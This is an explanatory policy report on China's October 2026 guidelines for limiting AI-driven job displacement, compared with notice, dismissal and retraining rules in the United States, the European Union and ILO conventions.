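# China's October 2026 guidelines on AI and employment, compared with responses to AI job losses in the United States, the European Union and other economies

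## How AI removes jobs and what governments can do about it

On 23 October 2026 the Chinese government published guidelines on keeping people in work as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through the economy. The guidelines, dated 16 October, come from the General Office of the State Council, the administrative office of China's cabinet. According to the state news agency Xinhua, in *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), they contain 18 tasks in six areas, including training, help for people who change jobs, and a mechanism for assessing the employment risks of AI projects.

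Governments elsewhere share this worry but have mostly chosen to act at different stages. In the United States, members of Congress introduced six bills on AI and work in the year to 15 March 2026. The bills mostly concern better data and more training, according to *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. In the European Union, an employer that plans to dismiss many people at once must first consult workers' representatives. China's State Council wants officials to consider jobs earlier, while a project is still under review. The Chinese government is also pushing hard for companies to adopt AI.

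### Three ways to lose work to AI

Job displacement means that people lose jobs, or are never hired for them, because AI does the work. News coverage mostly concerns dismissals. On 22 October, the day before the guidelines appeared, Barclays announced that it would cut 5,000 jobs, about 5 percent of its workforce, as it expanded its use of AI. Cameron (2026) reported in *AI is coming for bankers* that about 1,000 of those jobs had already gone. Executives told investors to expect "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive".

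A company can also cut jobs by not replacing people who resign or retire, and letting software or the remaining staff take over their work. Bank of America does this openly. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that about 1,300 people leave each month and the bank hires 1,000 replacements, according to *Bank of America is only replacing 75% of employees who leave* (Butcher, 2026). Headcount fell from about 213,000 at the start of the year to about 210,000 in September, while the bank was doubling its AI budget. These figures do not show how many of the 300 posts left empty each month were no longer needed because of AI.

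Cuts to entry-level hiring are even harder to detect, because the company may never advertise the job. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations where AI can do most of the tasks, employment in this age group was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap seems to come mainly from reduced hiring rather than more departures. The three economists call this a descriptive pattern and do not claim that AI explains all of it.

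Beginners may be easier to replace with AI because employers give them simpler work. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), researchers asked managers how willing they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Their willingness was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the tasks were more complex.

The channels overlap. If a trainee leaves and the company does not replace them, it has both left a post unfilled and made one fewer entry-level hire. Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the channels differ in whom they harm. Dismissals hurt people who already have work. A hiring freeze can protect those people at the expense of job seekers, and leaving posts unfilled shrinks a group of workers gradually. The channels can produce the same fall in employment, and Meng and Chen could not tell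 them apart in public American statistics.

The limited evidence so far suggests that AI reduces jobs more through lower hiring than through layoffs. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports a New York Fed survey of companies in and around New York. Among service companies that use AI, 4 percent had laid people off because of it in the previous six months. About 15 percent had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have over that period, though 13 percent had hired more. Daniel Keum, who teaches management at Columbia Business School, also told CBS News that the main channel "tends to be reduced hiring".

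Many jobs also change without disappearing. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) measured how much of the work described in 9.4 million American job advertisements generative AI could speed up. That share declined from the third quarter of 2023 onward. Companies shifting their hiring towards other jobs accounted for 52 percent of the decline, and companies rewriting the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39.5 percent. Workers whose tasks change may need retraining to keep their jobs.

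Laws that protect people against losing their work mostly apply to dismissals, not to unfilled posts or missing entry-level jobs. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, limits its treaty on the subject, the *Termination of Employment Convention, 1982*, to termination "at the initiative of the employer". The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 98/59/EC* (1998) similarly defines collective redundancies as dismissals by an employer for reasons unrelated to the individual workers. One practical reason is that a court can examine a dismissed worker's contract and the date it ends, whereas a graduate whom a company would have hired without AI has no contract and probably does not know that the job was ever a possibility.

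A departure agreed between employer and worker can count as a dismissal under one law and not under another. Allianz Partners, an insurance company with more than 22,000 employees, plans to cut 1,500 to 1,800 jobs across Europe and gives AI as a reason. It expects to do so through severance agreements, early retirement and similar offers, as Kahl (2026) reported in *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs*. The main American statute on layoffs does not count voluntary departures or retirements, whereas the Council of the European Union wanted other terminations initiated by the employer to count towards the total.

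### The tools, in the order in which they act

A government can step in before a company adopts an AI system, before the company dismisses anyone, or after the dismissals. It can also watch the labour market throughout.

Before a company adopts AI, officials can carry out an employment risk assessment, which estimates how many jobs the project may remove. Governments can go further by steering AI, using money, approvals or advice to push it towards some uses and away from others. China's State Council wants AI to go first to dangerous work and to sectors short of labour, as Yicai Global reported in *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. These early tools can in principle reach all three channels, since officials can estimate how many posts a system will make unnecessary whether the company plans to dismiss people or to stop hiring. But the estimate is a forecast that comes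 largely from the company, which has reasons to keep the number low and may not know how well the system will work.

Once a company has decided on job cuts, the law can still delay them or require the company to explain them. Advance notice means telling workers, and often the authorities, about the cuts before they take effect, which gives workers time to look for another job while they are still paid. The ILO convention requires consultation. An employer considering dismissals for economic or technological reasons must tell the workers' representatives the reasons, the number and categories of workers affected and the period over which the dismissals would happen, and must discuss ways to avoid the dismissals or soften their effects. The convention does not give the representatives a veto. They may come from a union or from a works council, a body that a company's employees elect and that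 the employer must inform and consult on certain decisions.

Dismissal protection limits the grounds on which an employer may end a contract, or makes the employer pay for ending it. The convention accepts reasons based on the worker's capacity or conduct, or on the "operational requirements" of the business. Replacing a claims handler with software looks like an operational requirement, so the worker's protection depends largely on how closely a court examines that reason. Under the convention, a court must be able to check whether the stated reason was the real one, but each country decides whether the court may also judge if the reason was good enough. An employer whose AI system does handle the claims will easily pass the first check but may fail the second.

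The main tools for helping workers after dismissal are severance pay, unemployment benefit and retraining. Severance pay is a sum paid when the contract ends, usually larger for longer service and higher wages. Unemployment benefit replaces part of the lost income for a time. The convention lets a country provide either or combine them. Both normally depend on having had a job, so they do little for young people who never got one. Retraining, which teaches people the skills for other work or for a changed version of their own, can be open to anyone and can begin well before a dismissal. Just over a third of the AI-using service companies in the New York Fed survey had retrained staff because of AI.

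Monitoring means continuously collecting data on where companies use AI and what happens to employment there. It does not save jobs by itself, but it can detect a fall in entry-level hiring, which dismissal rules would not cover. This depends on solving the problem of attribution, which means deciding whether AI caused a given job loss.

### Whom a rule binds

Two governments can both promise "advance notice" and mean very different things, because one text creates a right and the other offers advice.

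Some laws give workers a legal claim against their employer. When the US *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* applies, an employer must give 60 days' written notice of a layoff. An employer that fails to do so owes each affected employee back pay and benefits for each day of the violation, up to 60 days. Employees can sue for this money in federal court, but the court may not stop the layoff.

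Other rules bind the company and leave enforcement largely to public bodies. In the European Union, an employer planning collective redundancies must notify a public authority in writing. EUR-Lex's *Collective redundancies*, the official summary of the directive, explains that the dismissals can take effect no sooner than 30 days after the notification, and that the authority uses this time to look for solutions. Workers benefit from the delay, but whether a worker can go to court over a missing notification depends on the country, because each member state writes the directive into its own law.

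The General Office of China's State Council addressed the guidelines to provincial governments and to the council's ministries and agencies, according to the full text printed by the news portal 凤凰网 in *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026). Because the guidelines are instructions to officials, they do not bind companies or directly bind anyone who could be sued. They only "encourage" (鼓励) companies to warn workers in advance. This is an example of administrative direction, in which a government steers companies through instructions to officials, project reviews, funding and guidance, without giving workers rights they can enforce in court.

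Administrative direction is sometimes at least as effective as enforceable law. A company that needs an official's approval or a subsidised loan may take an official hint more seriously than the prospect of a lawsuit. Hints are also easy to issue and can cover matters such as hiring, where no worker has a contract to sue on. But their force depends on how much the official cares about them, and officials with targets for AI adoption may have other priorities. If an employer ignores the hint, the worker has to rely on ordinary labour law for a remedy.

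American law also relies partly on encouragement. Congress wrote in the WARN Act that employers outside the notice requirement "should, to the extent possible" warn their employees of permanent job cuts, but it attached no penalty. For those employers, American law on notice is about as weak as the Chinese guidelines.

### An insurer that wants to dismiss 120 people

A hypothetical case makes the countries easier to compare. An insurer employs 400 people at a single site, all full-time and on permanent contracts. It installs an AI system that reads claims, checks them against the customer's policy and proposes a payment. The insurer wants to dismiss 120 of the 400 within a month. The 120 work in several teams, none of which would close entirely.

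Countries count dismissals in different ways. Some laws set a number of dismissals, others a share of the workforce (30 percent in the insurer's case), and the count may cover one site or a period of 30 or 90 days. Closing a whole unit can trigger duties that cutting jobs across several teams does not. The insurer's duties, and whether the 120 workers have any recourse, therefore vary by country even when the software and the job losses are the same.

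A month is quick compared with the real cases. Kahl reported that Allianz Partners negotiated with its works councils for six months before its chief executive described the cuts in public. The invented insurer could also shrink more slowly by not replacing people who leave, like Bank of America, which by Butcher's account loses 8 to 8.5 percent of its staff a year. At that rate, going from 400 people to 280 would take about four years, and the insurer would dismiss no one and owe no severance or notice of dismissal. The more a country's law delays the 120 dismissals or raises their cost, the more attractive this slower route becomes. The people who then go without work are the ones the insurer would otherwise have hired.

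## What China's October 2026 guidelines say

The guidelines' Chinese title translates roughly as opinions on adapting to AI and helping to build an employment-friendly form of development. "Opinions" (意见) are a common type of Chinese government document in which a higher body sets aims and tasks for lower ones. The text that 凤凰网 printed opens with a statement of aims, then gives 18 numbered points in six areas, and closes with a passage on implementation.

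| Area | Points | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Job creation | 1–4 | New AI industries; support for small companies; start-ups; new occupations |
| Employment-friendly adoption | 5–7 | Jobs in traditional industries; slowing displacement; employment risk assessment |
| Skills | 8–9 | AI in schools and universities; AI training programme |
| Employment services | 10–12 | AI for delivering employment policy; better job services; help for people changing jobs |
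| Rights and social security | 13–15 | Rights of people who work alongside AI; insurance for flexible workers; pay |
| Monitoring and response | 16–18 | Early warning; surveys and research; emergency planning |

About a third of the points deal directly with people who may lose work to AI. Much of the rest promotes the technology. The General Office wants eastern provinces to build up core AI industries, and inland provinces to take on related work such as labelling data and making smart devices. Eligible AI companies can join an existing loan scheme for employers that keep or add staff, and small businesses are to get cheaper digital tools. On displacement, the General Office aims to slow or ease (减缓) the replacement of workers but does not promise to prevent it.

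### Legal rank

The guidelines rank below China's laws, administrative regulations and rules. The legislature, the National People's Congress, and its standing committee pass laws, the State Council issues regulations, and ministries and local governments make rules. In *人工智能就业风险审查*, a commentary for the Internet Law Review, Zhang Ying (2026) classes the guidelines as an administrative normative document (行政规范性文件), which guides government bodies but creates no new duty for companies. The General Office could not have added fines to them, because China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and rules to create penalties.

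The document matters despite its low rank. The General Office issued it with the State Council's consent, so provincial officials know it comes from the top of the government. Zhang Ying expects it to affect where officials direct money and how judges think about disputes over AI.

The wording of each point determines how much freedom officials have. They have little when told to pay unemployment benefit "on time and in full" (及时足额), and a great deal when told to "encourage" (鼓励) or "explore" (探索) something. Point 12 provides for both job-search help and unemployment benefit "in accordance with the rules" (按规定), which means existing rules, so it creates no new entitlement to either.

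### Slowing displacement

Under point 6, officials should promote AI first for dangerous jobs and jobs with labour shortages. In labour-intensive industries, they should manage the scope, intensity and pace of AI use "steadily and cautiously" (稳慎) and minimise the impact on workers.

Neither instruction stops a company from installing AI. The order of priority still allows AI to spread elsewhere, and the call for caution does not list the labour-intensive industries or define what pace would be too fast. A garment factory would presumably qualify as labour-intensive, but it is much less clear whether an insurer's claims department would. An official who wants to slow a company down has to use other powers, such as withholding a subsidy or pressuring a state-owned employer.

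Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University of China, sees the purpose as preventing a large short-term shock. Zhang argued in Beijing Daily's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026) that if technology changes gradually, workers can move to other industries or learn new skills, and the risks stay manageable. By this reasoning, a slower pace helps even if it saves no job permanently. But officials are starting late in some industries. Xinhua reported that by the end of 2025, more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted AI.

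### The unemployment buffer period

In the last sentence of point 6, the General Office encourages companies to explore setting up an unemployment buffer period (失业缓冲期), telling affected workers in advance and helping them move to other work while the business is adopting AI on a large scale. The sentence requires officials only to suggest the idea to companies.

The guidelines do not define the buffer period. They do not say how long it lasts, when it begins, whether the worker stays on full pay or who pays for it, and they put no number on "large scale". The buffer could be time before the worker loses the job, which fits the mention of advance notice, or support afterwards. Zhang Ying reads it as transition time that comes with career advice, training, job referrals and unemployment insurance. Zhang also considers the term significant because, by using it, the government concedes that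 AI will eliminate jobs and stops assuming that new technology automatically creates enough good ones.

Some readers have mistaken the encouragement to give notice for an obligation. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026), an article for the news organisation Caixin, described officials as "urging" companies to give notice, but an AI-generated digest on the same page described this as a requirement. The guidelines do not change China's existing binding rule on notice, in the Labour Contract Law, under which an employer must explain a large layoff to the union or the whole staff 30 days ahead.

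### Two tiers of employment risk assessment

Point 7 goes further than point 6 because it gives officials a procedure to follow. They are to set up a mechanism for assessing AI's employment risks, and the General Office divides projects into two tiers.

The first tier covers projects in fields subject to market-access control (市场准入) that may cause a "relatively large" shock to employment. China's central government keeps a national list of business activities that companies may enter only with official permission or not at all. When officials review a first-tier project, they must assess the employment risk at the same time. A driverless taxi service would plausibly fall into this tier, because the operator needs permission to put its cars on public roads and the service competes with many drivers.

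The second tier covers AI projects in all other fields. Officials assess these "in light of actual conditions" (结合实际), which could mean a full study or none. This looser tier has no size threshold, yet small projects in controlled fields seem to fall into neither tier.

Several gaps make it hard to predict how the mechanism will work. The guidelines do not define "application scenario project" (应用场景项目), the term for what officials assess. It might cover only projects that the government sponsors or reviews, or it might include any company's decision to install AI. The first-tier threshold is also circular, because someone has to estimate how many jobs are at risk to decide whether a project needs an assessment of how many jobs are at risk. For this initial estimate, the guidelines give no number of jobs, share of a workforce or method. They also do not say whether the company or an official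 makes the estimate, whether workers have a say or whether anyone publishes the result.

The largest gap in point 7 is what happens when an assessment finds that a project would remove many jobs. The only consequence it sets out is that the relevant departments must coordinate help for workers who have to change jobs. It doesn't authorise officials to refuse a project because of the jobs it would remove, but it doesn't forbid them to count those jobs against it either. Zhang and Fan wrote of assessing job risks "before approving" projects, which suggests that a company must pass the assessment to get approval, but the Chinese wording only places the assessment alongside the review. Zhang Ying likewise stresses that the assessment is not a separate licence, but thinks that its place inside the review could make it a real checkpoint once ministries write detailed rules. That seems plausible,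 since a company waiting for a permit has good reason to listen to the official handling its application.

### How an assessment might work

A partial model for these assessments already exists. The central government called for employment risk assessments in its "AI+" plan of August 2025, which promotes AI throughout the economy. A couple of months later, a Chinese standards group finalised a national standard with guidance on assessing the employment impact of generative AI, according to Matt Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. The guidance is very general, and nobody has to follow it. The General Office does not mention the standard in the guidelines, and point 7 also covers non-generative AI, such as the software in industrial robots.

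Voluntary guidance can become precise and binding over time. Sheehan compares the guidelines with China's rules on labelling AI-generated content. Regulators first required labelling in a 2021 regulation, which they hardly enforced. They then made the requirement more precise through a series of regulations and standards, finishing in autumn 2025. At the same speed, employment assessments would become precise and binding around 2029. Zhang Ying expects ministries and local governments to make the assessments a practical compliance step within one or two years. She advises companies to start keeping records now, including a statement of the effect on jobs whenever they approve an AI project.

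Whoever writes the method will have to decide what to count. For the insurer that wants to dismiss 120 of its 400 staff, a count of dismissals would give 120. If it also hired 15 people to run the AI system and check its decisions, the net loss would be 105. If it instead stopped replacing people who leave, a count of dismissals would give zero, even though the office would have 120 fewer claims handlers after about four years. The place also matters, because the loss of 120 jobs would barely affect a city of ten million but might well count as a large shock in a small county town.

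The company also supplies most of the information used in the assessment. Zhang Ying warns that an assessment based only on what companies volunteer will miss much of the real reduction in staff. A company that expects trouble if it reports large job losses can describe its AI project as a tool to help existing employees, then cut the jobs a year later and call it a reorganisation.

Earlier in 2026, Ma Yide, a legislator and law school dean, proposed a system stricter than point 7 and modelled on environmental impact assessment, according to the research firm China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments*. Companies that replace people with AI on a large scale would assess the effects beforehand and monitor them during the rollout. If a project removed more jobs than it created, the company would have to pay for retraining and help finding new work. Chinese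 law forbids developers to start building before the authorities approve their environmental assessment. Point 7 contains no comparable ban and does not require companies to pay for the support Ma proposed.

### Training and unemployment benefit

Point 9 covers training. Local governments already run digital courses, either as separate projects or to order for employers, and the General Office tells them to keep these in line with demand in the AI labour market. Local governments should also encourage graduates and other young people, migrant workers and the unemployed to take part. The guidelines call for more free online courses and more AI events in vocational skills competitions. They set no target for the number of people trained, though the government's five-year employment plan of June 2026 aims for 10 million subsidised training places a year across all vocational skills.

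Point 9 does not name people who still have a job that AI will soon replace, although its list of groups is open-ended. The courses prepare people to work or start a business in the AI field, which may suit a recent graduate better than a claims handler who has spent 25 years with one insurer.

Under point 12, "eligible" workers whose jobs AI has replaced can get career advice, training, job referrals and support for starting a business. Officials may have to determine whether AI caused a job loss before they can decide who is eligible, and the General Office provides no test for this. It also tells officials to pay unemployment insurance in full and on time to insured people who are out of work. The amount and duration of these payments are the same whether or not AI caused the job loss.

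China Policy reported that Ma had wanted much more support for unemployed workers, including several measures that the guidelines leave out. Ma proposed an official category of "technology-driven unemployment", with longer benefits and a living allowance during training so that people with families could afford to study full time. Companies that use AI heavily might have paid higher social insurance contributions to fund this.

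In point 14, the guidelines encourage flexible workers to join the pension scheme for urban employees and set out plans to expand a pilot scheme that covers platform workers, such as couriers, for injuries at work. These measures could help displaced workers who turn to food delivery or ride-hailing. They cover injury and old age but not loss of work, such as when a delivery robot replaces a courier.

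### Algorithms in personnel management

Point 13 concerns people who keep their jobs and work under or alongside AI. Officials should regulate the use of AI in personnel management and deal "according to law" (依法治理) with discrimination, fake job advertisements and violations of privacy or the right to rest that result from the misuse of algorithms. This wording is firmer than in point 6. Officials should also press companies to respect existing rights to pay, rest and safe working conditions. The General Office mostly asks for research on the new problems of sharing work with machines.

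The list of rights in point 13 does not include dismissal. Officials could still use the point to investigate discrimination if software helped the insurer choose the 120 people and picked mostly women. The government is also promoting some of the tools it wants to police. In point 11, the General Office encourages businesses to develop AI models for recruitment and automated job interviews.

### Surveys and emergency plans

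Points 16 to 18 cover how the government would gather information and respond to it. Under point 16, government departments should share their data on AI industries and employment and build models that monitor particular regions and sectors, so that they notice problems earlier.

Point 17 provides for a special survey of AI's effects on employment. It should track how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates and replaces, and how the demand for skills is changing. The guidelines also call for a group of research centres on AI and employment, using existing universities and institutes, and more research on how AI affects incomes. The General Office does not specify how often the survey will take place, whether companies must answer or whether outsiders will see the data. A survey that asks only about jobs replaced would miss jobs that companies never advertised.

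Point 18 adds AI to the risks covered by the government's existing mechanism for preventing large-scale unemployment. It requires officials to prepare response plans and jointly handle AI-related labour disputes. The link to large-scale unemployment gives the subject more political weight than its place near the end of the document suggests, because the employment plan for 2026 to 2030, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), treats avoiding such unemployment as the minimum officials must achieve.

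The concern here is the number of people affected and social stability. One insurer dismissing 120 people does not cause large-scale unemployment, but ten insurers in the same city might if they all buy similar software in the same year. The General Office does not set the level of job losses that would trigger a response plan or list what the plan should contain.

### Who carries it out

Departments for human resources and social security coordinate the work at every level of government, together with departments for development and reform. The second group faces different pressures from the first, and is headed by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planner. According to Sheehan, the country's leaders chose the NDRC in about 2023 to coordinate overall AI policy, partly to balance control of the technology with its development. The NDRC also helps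 compile the list of activities that need permission to enter, so it is well placed to write the missing rules for the first tier of assessments.

Provinces and ministries are to apply the guidelines in light of their own conditions and report major matters to the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. The guidelines do not assign a lead ministry to each task, and they set no deadline for establishing the assessment mechanism or conducting the first survey.

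The guidelines also provide no dedicated funding for displaced workers. They name several existing sources of money, including the loan scheme for employers and two state investment funds, but mention them in the points on creating AI businesses and jobs. Displaced workers can draw on ordinary unemployment insurance and whatever training budget their local government has. Nobody has set aside funds for the buffer period, so a company that tries one would presumably pay for it.

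### The insurer under the guidelines

If the insurer were in China, its plan might never reach an employment risk assessment. Officials attach the first-tier assessment to a market-access review. Insurance is a controlled field that companies need a licence to enter, but this insurer already has one, and buying software to read claims does not obviously lead to another review. Officials could still assess the project under the second tier if they heard about it and thought it worthwhile. A new company applying for a licence to run an insurance business almost entirely with AI would fit the first tier better, although it would have no staff of its own to dismiss and the jobs at risk would be at its competitors.

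The insurer plans to dismiss the 120 within a month. The guidelines do not make this unlawful. Local officials might encourage the insurer to try a buffer period, perhaps by giving six months' notice and moving some claims handlers to sales or customer service. If it refused, they could not penalise it under the guidelines. They might still persist, especially if the company were state-owned or the staff began to protest, since point 18 calls for them to deal with labour disputes over AI. The Labour Contract Law determines whether the insurer has valid grounds to end the contracts.

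The 120 dismissed workers could ask for career advice and training, and those with unemployment insurance could claim benefits under the usual rules. The insurer would not have to contribute to the retraining fund Ma had proposed.

If the insurer instead shrinks by not replacing people who leave, the guidelines offer little to the applicants it turns away, beyond a training course if they are young or unemployed. An assessment would include the lost posts only if officials counted vacancies as well as dismissals. Otherwise, officials would have to wait for the survey to learn about them.

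## Why China wants to steer the spread of AI

Chinese supporters of steering the spread of AI believe the country needs it. According to Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, the government counts on AI to sustain growth because the working-age population is shrinking, consumer spending is weak and the property market has been in crisis for years. Yang Zhiming, a former vice-minister of labour, told a conference that the yearly increase in skilled workers peaked at 12.45 million in 2010, and that growth fell to 0.4 percent last year. Yang also said that nobody can stop machines from replacing people, as Guo Jinhui (2026) reported in *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗？*.

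They also regard work as the foundation of social order. The October guidelines and the State Council's employment plan for 2026 to 2030 both open with the sentence "Employment is the most basic part of people's livelihoods" (就业是最基本的民生), and the plan adds that jobs affect the country's lasting stability. Among outside observers, Scanlon describes a tacit bargain in which people accept one-party rule in return for rising living standards, and jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China* says Beijing sees work as a moral duty that also keeps people off the streets.

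### The case for acting early

Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, doubts that companies on their own will strike the right balance between using AI to help workers and using it to replace them. In June 2026 Study Times, the newspaper of the Communist Party's school for senior officials, printed his argument on its front page. Cai (2026) argues in *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* that a company profits at once from replacing workers, whereas the benefits of creating jobs often go to society and take years to appear. Companies therefore lean towards replacement, even if AI could in theory create as many jobs as it destroys.

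Dismissing 120 people would cut the wage bill of the insurer with 400 employees within months. The insurer could instead keep them and use the software to settle difficult claims faster, but part of the gain would go to customers, and the insurer would get none of the state's savings on unemployment benefits.

Cai wants the government to correct the incentive by paying for part of the social benefit in advance, and to use laws, industrial policy and penalties. Cai also wants developers to build more tools that extend what workers can do, such as augmented reality combined with robots, which could let disadvantaged workers take on a wider range of jobs.

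Wei Qijia, a researcher at the NDRC's National Information Center, suggests that officials sort AI uses by type and restrain "unnecessary" replacement that brings no gain in social welfare, as Zhu Yanran (2026) reported in *国办发文定调！缓解AI就业替代，解法有哪些*. A robot that takes over dangerous work would easily meet this standard. The insurer is a harder case because it could argue that its customers get their money sooner, and Wei does not explain how to weigh that benefit against 120 jobs.

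The argument for acting early rests on uncertainty about how many jobs will be lost. At the 2026 Bund Summit, Cai said that this may be a brief quiet period before AI affects employment more strongly, and that nobody should rely on the technology to correct itself. Zhu Yanran reported that Cai wants China to use this time to adapt its institutions and develop industries such as services, where productivity is low and demand can still grow a lot.

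*Theorising AI's impact on China's employment future* (Cai, 2026), the introduction to a book on Chinese employment, describes two phases in AI's effect on jobs. In the first, AI removes low-skilled jobs and creates some higher-skilled ones, so better-trained workers have an advantage. In the second, AI matches or exceeds human intelligence and tends to replace all jobs, and traditional skills no longer protect workers. Cai sees the first phase everywhere and early signs of the second. If Cai is right, conventional retraining is more useful now than it will be later.

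The time it takes to earn a degree gives China another reason to act quickly. In *无论AI怎么发展，就业都必须“友好”*, Zhu Yonghua (2026), a commentator for a state-run news site in Hunan province, writes that a degree takes four years but AI can reshape demand for workers in three. Zhu cites ShanghaiTech University research, based on several hundred million job advertisements, which found that the popularity of a degree subject was only weakly related to demand four years later, with a correlation of 0.23.

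Chinese economists also draw on the "Engels' pause", a period of the Industrial Revolution when productivity rose sharply but workers stayed poor, as Friedrich Engels described in an 1845 book. Zhou Wen of Fudan University warns that AI could bring another such pause. Wang Song, who teaches economics at the Central Party School, attributes the original pause to how owners and workers shared the gains rather than to the machines. That explanation suits a government that wants AI and believes it can change how companies use it.

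### From a taxi dispute to a national plan

China's leaders were slow to worry about AI and jobs. Sheehan thinks this was because they had seen the economy absorb enormous upheavals. State-owned companies laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001, yet output per person grew about 25-fold from 1980 to 2020. After this, officials could reasonably expect growth to create enough new jobs again.

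A dispute in Wuhan helped to change their minds. The technology company Baidu was expanding its driverless taxi service there when, in late June 2024, a local taxi company published a letter about falling incomes. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, but people online seized on its complaint that robotaxis were taking drivers' "rice bowls", a Chinese expression for livelihoods. About two weeks later, a Baidu car hit a pedestrian. The injuries were not serious, but the row became one of the top topics on Chinese social media. According to Scanlon, the authorities then went several months without approving new Baidu vehicles or the company's expansion into more cities.

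Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that this seemingly small incident had changed official thinking. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by ordering robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, but found no record of this. If they did, it would help explain the response, since the party pays close attention to organised protest. In a similar case, an industry representative told Scanlon that the delivery company Meituan had limited its use of driverless vehicles because the government wanted to protect couriers.

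The dispute came when many young people could not find work. In March 2026 the unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 who were not in school was 16.9 percent. It had reached 18.9 percent in August 2025, the highest since the statistics office changed its method after mid-2023, according to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*. How much of this unemployment is due to AI is unknown. The August peak followed a wave of new graduates, and Scanlon also points to weak hiring by private companies and the property slump. According to jasmi.news, a small service sector and graduates' reluctance to do heavy manual work also contribute.

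In August 2025 the State Council made the spread of AI a national goal with deadlines. Its "AI+" opinions, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), call for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. These targets are narrower than AI adoption across whole sectors, which is how commentators often describe them.

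In the English translation published by Georgetown University, the document's clause on employment risk assessment tells officials to use AI to assess risks to employment. Sheehan reads it as telling them to assess the risks that come from AI. The October guidelines support Sheehan's reading, because they use almost the same Chinese phrase for assessing AI projects. The clause also tells officials to guide innovation towards areas with more potential to create jobs, but it contains no numbers or deadlines. Hunan province nevertheless stressed employment risk assessments in its own AI+ plan two months later, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs.

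China's official language on AI and jobs became more direct in 2025. The first version of its national AI safety framework, in 2024, referred vaguely to AI "transforming traditional views on employment". The second version, in September 2025, warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

Two small surveys by Sheehan suggest that policy experts had become more worried about jobs too. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Sheehan asked roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. Jobs came sixth in 2024 and second in 2026, almost level with misinformation. With so few participants, a few different answers could move a risk several places. Sheehan also warns of selection bias and says the rankings may not reflect what participants believe. The surveys are better evidence of what well-connected specialists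 talk about than of Chinese opinion.

On 27 January 2026 the labour ministry promised policy documents on employment and AI. In March the government's annual work report mentioned for the first time measures to promote employment as AI develops, as Tu Jianmin (2026) noted in *化解“AI换人”焦虑，关键在高质量就业*, a commentary for Hangzhou Daily. The October guidelines appear to be the main document the ministry promised.

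The October guidelines followed an employment plan for 2026 to 2030, which the State Council signed on 11 June and published on 17 June, according to The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs*. The plan says officials must assess how major policies and projects of all kinds affect employment, and give the number of jobs important weight in investment projects. They should be cautious about policies that would clearly reduce employment, and keep tracking jobs after a project starts. The AI assessments in the October guidelines are therefore part of a wider attempt to make officials consider jobs before they spend money.

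The plan also calls for an early-warning system for AI-related job risks and allows local governments that can afford it to set up reserve funds for employment emergencies. According to an AI-generated digest from Caixin Global, Professor Ouyang Jun called the assessment mechanism a "very significant signal" but warned that it could conflict with other policy goals.

### Work before welfare

Xi Jinping, China's leader, distrusts the idea of letting companies replace workers freely and supporting the people who lose their jobs. In a 2021 speech he said China must avoid "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism", and he accused some Latin American governments of creating "a group of lazy people with unearned incomes". According to Sheehan, Xi is partly concerned that governments promise more than they can afford, but he also has a deeper ideological objection.

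When unemployment benefits are modest, keeping people in work is more attractive because losing a job does more harm to the worker and gives the government more reason to fear protests. Delaying a dismissal or moving the worker to another post also puts much of the cost on the employer. The employment plan reflects this preference. It calls for unemployment insurance to help prevent unemployment as well as support people who are out of work, and it promises wider coverage but only a "reasonable" level of benefit.

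Money is another obstacle to generous support. From 2016 to 2020, the central government committed 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) to help an estimated 1.3 million coal workers who had lost their jobs, or about 77,000 yuan each. Beijing expected local governments to contribute similar sums. Stephen G. doubts that they could do so again, because many are deep in debt and some struggle to pay their staff.

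Several Chinese proposals would nevertheless give displaced workers more help. In 2025 Liu Qingfeng, founder of the AI company iFlytek and a member of the national legislature, called for special insurance against unemployment caused by AI and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. The October guidelines include a similar buffer period but don't specify its length. Lü Guoquan, a senior official in the national trade union federation, suggested extra taxes of 0.5 to 3 percent to pay for unemployment benefits, and a rule against replacing more than 30 percent of the workers in one position. An opinion article in China Daily (2026) proposed an AI tax to fund a basic income and retraining.

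Cai goes further on welfare than the guidelines do, but presents the changes as extensions of China's existing programmes. Cai suggests that the idea of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could guide China in raising the minimum living allowance it pays to poor households and extending it to more people. Cai would also move the minimum wage closer to a living wage and give all older people a basic pension, even if they had not paid contributions.

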